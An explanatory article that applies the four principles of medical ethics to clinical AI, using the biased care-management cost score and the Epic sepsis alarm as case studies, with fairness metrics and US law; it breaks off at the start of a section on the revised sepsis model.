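# Autonomy, Beneficence and Justice as Tests of Clinical AI

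## The four principles and how they are used to test a decision

Principlism is an approach to medical ethics that judges decisions by four general principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook whose eighth and final edition appeared in 2019. It has influenced the field more than any other approach. Doctors, nurses and ethics committees use the principles to think through questions such as whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, or who should have the last bed in intensive care.

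Many of these decisions now involve clinical AI, which is software that predicts, classifies, recommends or decides in patient care. It ranges from simple statistical scores to language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in words. When a hospital lets such a system determine who gets a nurse's visit, the choice can help or harm patients much as a doctor's would, so it is reasonable to test the system against the same four principles. Some writers would add a fifth principle, explicability, which holds that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and that someone should answer for it. Others would borrow from public health ethics, which concerns measures that institutions apply to whole populations.

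### From three principles to four

The principles began in research on human subjects. In July 1974 the US Congress created a National Commission to identify the basic principles such research should follow. Existing codes consisted of rules that sometimes conflicted and were often hard to apply, and some researchers had abused their subjects. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, for instance, investigators kept effective treatment from poor, rural black men to avoid interrupting the project. The federal health department published the Commission's conclusions in April 1979 as *The Belmont Report*.

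The Commission named three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to run their own lives, and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means following two rules, "do not harm" and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. The Commission warned that these principles would not always resolve a problem beyond dispute.

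Beauchamp worked on the *Belmont Report*, and the staff list in the Federal Register's printing names him under philosophy. In their textbook, he and Childress turned from research to health care generally, replaced respect for persons with respect for autonomy, and separated non-maleficence from beneficence. *A context-specific analysis of ethical principles relevant for AI-assisted decision-making* (Schlicht and Räker, 2023) summarises the reason for the separation from the textbook's eighth edition. Non-maleficence consists of prohibitions that everyone must observe towards everyone, and these can justify a legal ban. Beneficence consists of positive requirements, which people need not always follow impartially and which seldom justify punishment. For example, a surgeon may not injure anybody, but she has no duty to operate on everybody.

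The four principles can be applied to an ordinary prescription, such as a blood-thinning drug for a seventy-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. The drug would lower her risk of a stroke but raise her risk of a serious bleed.

- **Respect for autonomy** is the duty to let capable patients make informed and uncoerced choices. Her doctor must leave her free to decline, and must also explain both risks in terms she can use.
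- **Beneficence** is the duty to act for her good, weighing benefits against risks and costs. The doctor should recommend the drug only if, for a patient like her, the strokes it prevents matter more than the bleeds it causes.
- **Non-maleficence** is the duty not to cause harm. Here it mostly means care over the dose, her kidneys and her other medicines.
- **Justice** is the duty to distribute benefits, burdens and scarce care fairly. If the drug requires regular blood tests and the clinic has few appointments, someone must decide who gets them, and a patient who speaks little English should have the same chance as one who speaks it well.

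### What happens when they conflict

None of the four principles is absolute. Beauchamp and Childress took this idea from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who used the term *prima facie* for duties that bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024), notes a case for the term *pro tanto* ("as far as it goes") instead, because an overridden duty is still a real reason, perhaps with all its original force. For example, a doctor who breaks a patient's confidence to warn someone in danger still needs to justify breaking it.

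The standard example is an adult Jehovah's Witness, fully capable of deciding, who refuses a blood transfusion he will probably die without. His faith teaches that anyone who accepts a transfusion loses eternal salvation. Respect for autonomy favours honouring the refusal. Beneficence and non-maleficence appear to favour the transfusion, since a doctor who withholds a proven treatment does so deliberately and can foresee the harm. The British ethicist Raanan Gillon argued that the principles do not conflict in this case. By the patient's own values, losing salvation is a far worse harm than death, so beneficence also favours honouring the refusal.

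Macklin (2003), in *Applying the four principles*, accepted Gillon's conclusion but showed how much it depends on the facts he assumed. Suppose the man is the only earner for a wife and four children, who would lose their health insurance if he died. If the doctor counts their losses, the refusal may do more harm than good, and the principles conflict after all. The decision then depends on whom the doctor owes beneficence to. Macklin answers that doctors have stronger duties to their patients than to families or communities, so the patient's own assessment of good and bad should come first.

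Such a conflict can be handled in two ways. The first is specification, which the philosopher Henry Richardson put forward in 1990 because he thought that weighing principles by intuition suffered from "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". Specifying a principle means turning it into a rule about who must do what, when and by what means. "Respect patients' choices" might become a rule that the treating doctor must not transfuse an adult who is capable of deciding, understands that refusal will probably kill him, and has repeated the refusal in private. The rule mentions privacy because, as Macklin points out, some Witnesses are said to refuse blood in front of relatives or a church elder but accept it when alone with a doctor. Because the rule is limited to adults, it does not cover a two-year-old whose parents refuse on the child's behalf. Macklin thinks doctors should transfuse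 that child, who has no beliefs yet on which to prefer salvation to a healthy life.

Beauchamp and Childress took up specification but kept the second method, balancing, for conflicts that remain. To balance is to judge which principle weighs more in a particular case. So that this should be more than a hunch, they laid down conditions for acting on one norm at the expense of another. Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, quotes five of them from the 1994 edition, which in substance are these:

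1. There are better reasons for the overriding norm than for the one it infringes.
2. The aim that justifies the infringement has a realistic prospect of success.
3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim.
5. The person who acts tries to minimise its bad effects.

A doctor who wants to transfuse the Witness against his will can probably meet the second condition, since the blood would save him. She fails the third if a treatment without blood would also work, and Gillon did not think its extra cost a good enough reason to withhold it. If there is no such treatment, she has only the first condition to go on, which amounts to the original question of whether his life or his refusal weighs more. This is Tomlinson's objection. The last four conditions help people find a course of action that infringes less, but they don't help once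 the conflict is shown to be real. He finds the same gap in Beauchamp and Childress's own example of a doctor who breaks a promise to take her son to the library because a patient will die without her. No one has given a reason why a life outweighs a promise, even though everyone agrees with her choice.

Tomlinson is right about the first condition, though the other four seem more useful than his argument suggests. Beauchamp and Childress relied on considerations of that kind to reject compulsory HIV testing before marriage, which several American states once required. They could reject it without ranking liberty against health, because it found few cases that voluntary testing would miss and counselling protected spouses better. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) raises a deeper worry. It argues that both specification and balancing depend on some view of what is good and bad for human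 beings, which principlism does not supply. The transfusion case supports this, since Gillon's solution works only if the patient's view of what is good for him is the one that counts.

### What justice distributes by

Almost everyone accepts that equals should be treated equally, but it is hard to say in what respect people are equal. The Belmont Report lists five formulas for a just distribution: to each an equal share, or to each according to need, effort, contribution to society, or merit. Effort, contribution and merit have little appeal as ways of choosing between patients. Debates about scarce care usually concern equal shares and need, along with expected benefit and priority to the worst off, two rules the report does not list.

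A hypothetical case shows how they differ. A heart clinic has one free place and three candidates. An 80-year-old man is currently the sickest and would gain about one year of life from treatment. A 60-year-old woman is less ill and would gain ten years. A 25-year-old man has been ill since childhood and would gain five years.

Under equal shares the clinic cannot divide the place, so it holds a lottery. Under need the place goes to the man of eighty. A clinic that distributes by expected benefit, as a utilitarian would, chooses the woman, because that buys the most life. Priority to the worst off favours the man of twenty-five, if "worst off" means having had the fewest healthy years so far; if it means being sickest today, the rule comes close to need and the eldest wins again. (The best-known theory that gives special standing to the worst off is that of John Rawls, who was writing about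 the basic institutions of a society and not about waiting lists.)

Each rule has a familiar drawback. A lottery may give the place to the person who gains least from it. Allocating by need can direct care to someone it will hardly help. Allocating by expected benefit disadvantages people with a poor outlook, including those whose outlook is poor because they have had bad housing or bad care. Giving priority to the worst off may mean giving one person a small gain instead of giving another a large one. Beauchamp and Childress endorse no single rule and expect policymakers to combine elements of several theories case by case. But any program that ranks patients follows some rule of distribution, even if its designers never discussed one.

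### The charge that the principles are only a checklist

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" in 1990 as a criticism. In *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, Annoni (2026) reconstructs the dispute that followed. Clouser and Gert argued that a genuine moral principle summarizes a theory. When it is unclear how Mill's principle of utility applies to a case, one can work out the answer from utilitarianism. They objected that the four principles draw on pieces of several incompatible theories and have no single theory behind them. As a result, Clouser (1995) argued in *Common Morality as an Alternative to Principlism*, the principles have no content of their own. In a later book with Charles Culver, Clouser and Gert called justice the prime example of a principle that serves merely as a checklist, because it reminds people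 to care about distribution but endorses no account of what a just distribution is. Two committees could specify and balance the same principles, reach opposite conclusions, and both claim to have followed the method.

Gert's alternative starts from a public system of moral rules that everyone already knows, such as those against killing and deceiving. To judge an exception, one describes the case in terms anyone could understand and asks what would follow if everyone knew such exceptions were allowed. He and his co-authors also held that beneficence, and much of respect for autonomy, blur the distinction between rules and ideals. In their view, morality encourages people to relieve suffering but does not require it, since no one could relieve everyone's suffering.

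Beauchamp and Childress conceded that they had never claimed to offer a general ethical theory, and that until someone specifies the principles, it is unreasonable to expect more than a scheme for classifying moral norms. But they argued that clinicians already bring laws, professional codes, moral intuitions and a common morality (norms that people share across communities) to a case, and that the principles organize this material. On ideals, they answered that some beneficence is obligatory, and that Gert himself accepted a duty to help a child who collapses in one's arms.

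Annoni thinks this last reply gives too much weight to what Gert regarded as a single exception. He thinks a better reply is that doctors and nurses have positive duties to their patients because of their professional role, whatever strangers owe each other, and Gert's side had partly conceded this. He also thinks Beauchamp and Childress explain where the principles get their content but not why people should follow it. A hospital might specify justice in a way that favours its own efficiency, and the framework has no standard of impartiality for objecting to this.

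That criticism is hard to answer. But Gert and his colleagues themselves observed that general principles had made agreement possible on the Commission, whose members would never have agreed on a detailed account of morality. Hospital committees are in much the same position, so a checklist is a reasonable place for them to start, provided they then write down the rule they intend to follow and defend it to people who might be worse off under it.

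### Turning a principle into a test

Testing an automated decision against a principle requires a question, the evidence that would answer it, and a person who must give the answer. All three depend on what the system does. Many systems produce a risk score, which is the predicted chance or size of some outcome, and act when the score passes a threshold. Others label images, rank patients for treatment, or reply in words.

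Systems also differ in how much they leave to staff. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024) uses an existing classification in which a conventional system gives the doctor a statement to consider, an integrative one collects the patient's data and enters it in the record by itself, and a fully automated one makes the decision. The paper criticizes regulators for requesting a "human in the loop" without explaining what that human is supposed to do. It is similarly unclear who answers for a result, so it is best to name that person in each case.

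Much of the evidence consists of a few standard measures. In a hypothetical example, a hospital has an alarm that predicts which patients will fall, and runs it silently on 1,000 patients so that no nurse acts on it.

| | Fell | Did not fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| No alarm | 10 | 750 | 760 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the system catches, here 40 of the 50 who fell, or 80 per cent. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40 of 240, or about 17 per cent, so five in six are false. If the hospital raises the threshold, it will get fewer false alarms, but the system will generally miss more falls.

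Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. On wards where only 10 patients in 1,000 fall, an alarm with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would catch 8 of them and sound for about 208 who would not fall, so fewer than 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A value measured at one hospital may therefore be misleading at another.

*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match the rate at which the event occurs. If the model gives a hundred patients a 10 per cent risk each, about ten of them should fall. If twenty do, its predictions are too low. The model may still rank patients correctly, since halving every risk does not change their order, but a nurse who relies on the number itself will underestimate the risk.

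With these measures the four principles yield questions that someone can actually answer about the alarm once it is in use.

| Principle | Question | Evidence | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Do patients know about the alarm, and can they decline what follows from it? | What staff tell patients; how many decline | The senior nurse on the ward |
| Beneficence | Do fewer patients fall because of it? | Falls on comparable wards with and without the alarm | The hospital managers who bought it |
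| Non-maleficence | What harm do its errors do? | Restraints, broken sleep and lost staff time after false alarms; injuries after missed falls | The managers and the manufacturer |
| Justice | Do some groups get worse predictions or less help? | Sensitivity and calibration for each group; who gets the extra care | Whoever sets the threshold and the staffing |

An accurate alarm can still fail the test of beneficence. It may warn of 80 per cent of falls but prevent none if nurses ignore it or have no time to respond. Measurement alone cannot settle whether the alarm is used justly, because someone must first choose how to distribute care. If the ward has staff for 100 extra checks and the alarm sounds for 240 patients, managers must decide whether to prioritise patients by risk, likely benefit or something else.

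### What nurses and residents mean by the principles

People who agree on the questions may still disagree about what the words in them mean. Between October 2021 and May 2022, Schlicht and Räker interviewed nurses and residents in German long-term care homes, and analysed the answers of 15 nurses and 13 residents. They presented three situations: a resident refuses bodily care, a resident refuses social contact, and a nurse on a short-staffed shift must choose between comforting one person and providing routine care to many. Each situation had two versions, one in which the nurse decides unaided and one in which an AI system supports her. The interviewers did not define the principles, to avoid steering the answers.

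The participants disagreed about justice. Some thought a nurse should give everyone equal time, even if one resident seems to need her more. Others wanted time to follow need, though several saw that residents who cannot express their needs would then get less of it. Participants also described autonomy in two ways. Many regarded the resident as the decision-maker, whom the nurse should inform and then leave free. Many also described what the researchers call relational autonomy, in which a person decides with the help of others, and a nurse can respect a resident with dementia by preserving his sense of who he is, even when he can no longer choose alone. The difference matters to a designer because a system that records a refusal and closes the task suits the first idea of autonomy, while the second requires somebody to sit down with the resident and find out why he refused.

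The study is small and provides limited evidence. The researchers built the situations around the three principles they meant to study and drew their first categories from research questions that named those principles, so finding them in the answers is not very surprising. They left out non-maleficence, partly to avoid distressing the residents. They also interviewed only residents without cognitive impairment, although the hardest questions about autonomy concern residents with it. The disagreements are more persuasive because the design did not require people to disagree.

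Participants also disagreed about how AI would affect the principles. One nurse hoped that software would prioritize work more objectively, guided by residents' needs and less by emotion. Another expected a data-driven system to be "very pragmatic" and recommend whatever served the larger number of residents, regardless of how any of them felt. Neither was describing an existing product, and which of them is right will depend on what the designers count as need.

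## A risk score that used cost to measure need

A risk score widely used in the United States used patients' future medical bills to measure their need. Hospitals and insurers relied on it to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These services are expensive, so the programs cannot take everyone. Health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

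Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the score at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs and predictions and the patients' later records, which outside researchers can rarely get for a commercial product, so they could measure the score's bias and find its cause.

### What the score decided

The hospital calculated a score for each patient in every enrolment period. It automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, her primary-care doctor received some background data and a prompt to consider enrolling her.

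The manufacturer had trained the model on insurance claims. The model used each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs from one year's claims to predict total medical spending in the next year. The inputs did not include race. Spending served as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the thing that matters. It was a plausible proxy because sicker people generally cost more, insurers record costs in detail, and the programs existed partly to save money. It was also a common choice, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost.

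### Equal scores and unequal illness

The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all with insurance. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so the gap did not come merely from the way doctors record diagnoses.

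The researchers used a simulation to estimate how this affected enrolment. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients being compared were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

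The second figure measures the size of the bias, but it does not predict the effect of correcting the score. The swaps used each patient's actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance. They also moved only White patients below the line and only Black patients above it, so a very sick White patient who started below the line stayed there.

The score was nevertheless well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

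Both findings can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost less than White patients who were equally ill. The difference averaged $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues draw the likely reasons from earlier research. Poorer patients, even those with insurance, find it harder to travel to a clinic or to leave work and children. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one trial, Black patients who were randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues do not establish how much each reason contributed at this hospital.

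### A two-patient example

An example with invented figures shows how the proxy produces the gap. Suppose each chronic condition adds $1,800 a year to a patient's bills. Anna and Beth both have four conditions. Anna sees her specialists regularly, and her bills come to $9,000 a year. Beth cannot leave work for most of her appointments, so her bills are $1,800 a year lower than Anna's would be at the same level of illness. The model predicts both women's costs perfectly, and the hospital enrols anyone whose predicted cost is at least $9,000 a year.

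| | Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual cost | Enrolled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | $9,000 | Yes |
| Beth | 4 | $7,200 | No |
| Beth, after another illness | 5 | $9,000 | Yes |

Beth gets a nurse only after she develops a fifth condition. At that point she and Anna have the same score, and the model correctly predicts what each will cost, but Beth is sicker. If patients in Beth's position are more often Black, the hospital will find the same pattern the researchers found, even though the model doesn't use race as an input. Improving the cost predictions would not help Beth, because they are already perfect.

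### Accurate about cost and unfair about need

The score meets the test of justice if it is calibrated to the criterion the hospital means to use in allocating places in the program. If the program should go to the sickest patients, the scores should be compared with how ill patients are, and the score fails that test.

Care-management programs do not reduce costs overall. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, they mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital might argue that it distributes care by expected benefit, and that the most expensive patients offer the largest savings. But on their account, a hospital interested in savings should try to predict avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

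To test how much the target matters, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| The model predicts | Share of all costs in this group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
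|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Using chronic conditions instead of total cost to measure need nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected group's share of all spending fell by about a quarter, but its share of avoidable spending, which is the part the program can hope to reduce, hardly changed. The case for using total cost is therefore weak even on financial grounds.

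None of the three models predicts how much a patient would gain from the program. Hospitals assume that the neediest patients gain most, but this may not hold for patients whose conditions nurses can do little about. To allocate places by benefit, a hospital would need evidence of how much the program helps different kinds of patients.

The doctors who made the final decisions did little to correct the score's bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen the sickest patients at each score level. According to the paper, doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent could easily be due to chance.

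### Why the definitions of fairness conflict

Statisticians have proposed several definitions of a fair prediction. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for their students, reprint a 2018 paper by Joshua Loftus and colleagues that sets out the main ones:

- **Calibration** holds if a given prediction is equally likely to be correct in every group.
- **Equalised odds** holds if the model catches the same share of true cases in every group and raises false alarms for the same share of everyone else.
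- **Demographic parity** holds if the model selects the same share of every group.

These definitions conflict whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in the other (the groups have different base rates). Suppose 50 of 100 patients in group A will deteriorate this year, and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, an alarm sounds for 80 per cent of the patients who will deteriorate and 20 per cent of those who will not, so it satisfies equalised odds. In group A it sounds for 40 patients who will deteriorate and 10 who will not, so 80 per cent of its alarms are correct. In group B it sounds for 16 who will deteriorate and 16 who will not, so only half are correct, and calibration fails.

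The hospital could adjust the alarm until 80 per cent of group B's alarms were also correct. If the alarm still caught 16 patients, it could give false alarms for only 4 of the other 80, or 5 per cent. Group A's false-alarm rate would still be 20 per cent, so the alarm would be calibrated but would no longer satisfy equalised odds.

The conflict is general because positive predictive value depends on the base rate, as it did for the falls alarm. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, it equals

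*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When only *p* differs between the groups, this value must differ too, unless the alarm gives no false alarms or detects no true cases. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that calibration and equalised odds can both hold only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal base rates. Even perfect prediction would violate demographic parity here, because the alarm would sound for 50 patients in one group and 20 in the other.

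The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict whether a prisoner would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that it violated equalised odds and accused its maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination. Northpointe answered that the same predictions were calibrated.

Fairness tests give even more varied results for the care-management score. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those scoring above the 97th percentile. The score therefore favoured them by demographic parity, was roughly neutral by calibration for cost, and was biased against them by calibration for illness. More data would not settle which test is right. The hospital must specify what justice means, for example that equally ill patients should have the same chance of a place, before an analyst can measure whether the score is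 just.

### The levelling-down objection

Making outcomes equal can leave some patients worse off without helping anyone. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of cancers in one group and 70 per cent in another. If its developers must equalise the two figures and cannot raise the lower one, they can comply by reducing the higher one to 70. The model will then miss twenty more of every hundred cancers in the first group, and nobody in the second group will benefit. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to equality. An egalitarian can reply that equality has some value even here, without thinking that it justifies missing twenty more cancers.

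The objection is much weaker against correcting the care-management score. The program has a limited number of places, so when a healthier patient loses one, a sicker patient gets it. The patient who loses the place has a complaint, and the hospital owes her an answer. It can tell her that someone else was more ill, which would be as good a reason if both patients were White. It can also reduce how many people lose places by paying for more of them.

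The objection does rule out correcting a model by making predictions worse for one group merely to match another. Developers should look for better data or a better target, and accept a loss to some patients only when others with a stronger claim gain from it.

### What the patients were owed

Correcting the score helps future patients but not those the hospital has already passed over. In *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, de Kok argues that the public debate about the score, which he identifies as a product of the company Optum, concentrated on accountability and racial bias and "strangely ignored the directly affected individuals". Most patients did not know how the hospital used their data or reached its conclusions. He adds that Optum's first response emphasised future improvements to the model rather than the harm already done.

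De Kok somewhat overstates the harm when he writes that the algorithm overlooked more than half of the Black patients with complex conditions. The study estimated the racial make-up of the group the hospital selected, not the share of all such patients the algorithm missed. But his main point does not depend on that figure. He proposes the term "AI-trogenic harm", modelled on "iatrogenic harm", meaning harm caused by medical care, for cases in which data, design and institutional habits combine to injure patients and no single clinician is at fault.

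De Kok says less about what these patients were owed. A hospital could start by rescoring its old records with a better measure of need than cost, which would identify many of the people who should have had a place in the care program. Respect for autonomy is a reason to tell them, since they cannot ask for help they do not know they missed, and beneficence is a reason to offer a place now to those who are still ill.

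Compensation is harder, because nobody can show that a particular patient would have avoided a hospital stay if a nurse had been calling her. A hospital might also argue that it injured no one and merely failed to provide a benefit. That would be a reasonable defence for a stranger, but it is a poor one for a hospital that had accepted these people as its patients and was using a faulty rule to choose among them.

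*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes this score among several cases in which responsibility for a clinical AI system was unclear or poorly exercised. The paper proposes that institutions assign responsibility for each stage of a system's life, including investigating incidents, informing patients and providing redress. The law does not yet require all of these measures.

### The product, later audits and the law

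After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then built a test version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to put such improvements into a later release, but the 84 per cent reduction came from the test version, not from a product that hospitals were using.

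A risk score that predicts illness rather than its cost can still be less accurate for people who differ from the average. European doctors use SCORE2 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and its developers calibrated it to the average risk in each of four European regions. Dutch studies have since found that it performs worse for people of low socioeconomic status and for those of non-Dutch origin, according to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025).

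In May 2024 the US federal health department issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the rule concerns tools that support decisions about patients' care. The law firm Manatt, in *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, notes that it covers tools for assessing risk and eligibility and requires organisations to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that could discriminate. This duty applies to tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex or age. The care-management score used age and sex, so a hospital could have identified it for review and still had no hint of the racial gap.

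In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the other provisions, including section 92.210, remain in force.

The larger change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programs. Regulations from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had long prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect, or "disparate impact", even when nobody intended it. On 23 July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability with immediate effect, following a similar rule that the Department of Justice (2025) had issued the previous December. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance their decisions by race. The National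 Health Law Program had objected to the Justice Department's rule, saying it would make discriminatory effects in health care harder to identify and remedy.

A test of intent is likely to miss the bias in a score that omits race and whose makers did not foresee the problem. HHS also removed a requirement that organisations that had discriminated by race take steps to overcome the effects, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains. Individuals cannot seek a remedy for disparate impact by suing under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled out such lawsuits in 2001.

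The HHS change applies only to Title VI. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557 also follows a disparate-impact model. That would leave patients some protection, but how far Section 1557 covers unintended effects is now open to dispute.

HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. If a hospital finds a racial gap in its score and keeps using the score, that decision could count against the hospital, so some hospitals may choose not to check for one. A hospital that does find a gap can change what the score predicts without running into the department's objection to racial balancing. The new model can rank patients by how sick they are likely to be instead of by cost, and still leave race out as the old one did.

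## A sepsis alarm adopted before its benefit was shown

The Epic Sepsis Model is software that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, and doctors are often certain of it only afterwards. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they begin, so a few hours' warning could save lives.

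Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis alarm before anyone outside the company that developed it had tested it thoroughly. The main ethical questions are whether the alarm helped patients (beneficence) and how much its mistakes harmed them (non-maleficence), whereas the care-management score mainly raised a question of justice.

### How the alarm worked and why hospitals adopted it

Epic Systems makes electronic health records, and by 2021 more than half of American hospitals and health systems used its software. It developed the first version of the sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations and released it in 2018. The model combined information from the patient's record, such as laboratory results and medication orders, into a score from 0 to 100. It updated the score every 15 to 20 minutes throughout the stay. Epic suggested that hospitals set the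 alert threshold between 5 and 8.

Epic's sepsis model was part of software that hospitals already had, which probably made it easy to adopt. Hospitals also had reason to want it, because federal agencies judged them on sepsis and international guidelines strongly recommended screening for it. Epic reported good accuracy, but the model was proprietary, so outsiders could not easily check the claim. Agyei treats the case as one in which nobody was clearly responsible for validating and monitoring the system.

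### The 2021 evaluation

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted an alert whenever the score reached 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7 per cent. Their published figures are enough to complete the table.

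| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18 per cent of all stays. Its sensitivity was 33 per cent, so it missed two of every three cases. Its positive predictive value was 12 per cent, meaning staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The absence of an alert was also little reassurance, since sepsis occurred in 5.4 per cent of stays without one, compared with 6.6 per cent of all stays.

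The researchers also measured discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients. The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

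Singh explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis, but Singh pointed out that they miss some cases. Using a clinician's response as a proxy for the disease is the same kind of mistake as using cost to measure need.

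Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital would do before using the model. But at a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it did miss, and the AUROC would have been the same because it covers every possible threshold.

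Epic's other argument was better. Epic said the model is meant to find patients whom doctors might overlook, and that in real use it would probably have identified 183 of them. These were the flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors had promptly treated the other 660 flagged patients with sepsis. On these figures, staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

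### Predicting what doctors already suspected

An alert is of little use if the doctor has already started treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after treatment had started. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9 per cent of them with sepsis, and repeated the evaluation with earlier and earlier cut-off points. They inferred that a doctor suspected sepsis from orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood in severe illness.

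| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that a doctor suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5 per cent of alerts were correct, about what the hospital would have achieved by picking patients at random. Part of the decline may be because records contain little information early in a stay, which the researchers tried to allow for. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspected that some of the model's data reflected doctors' own suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

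Results elsewhere were consistent with this. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) reported a median warning time of zero minutes at two county emergency departments in Texas.

### The revised model

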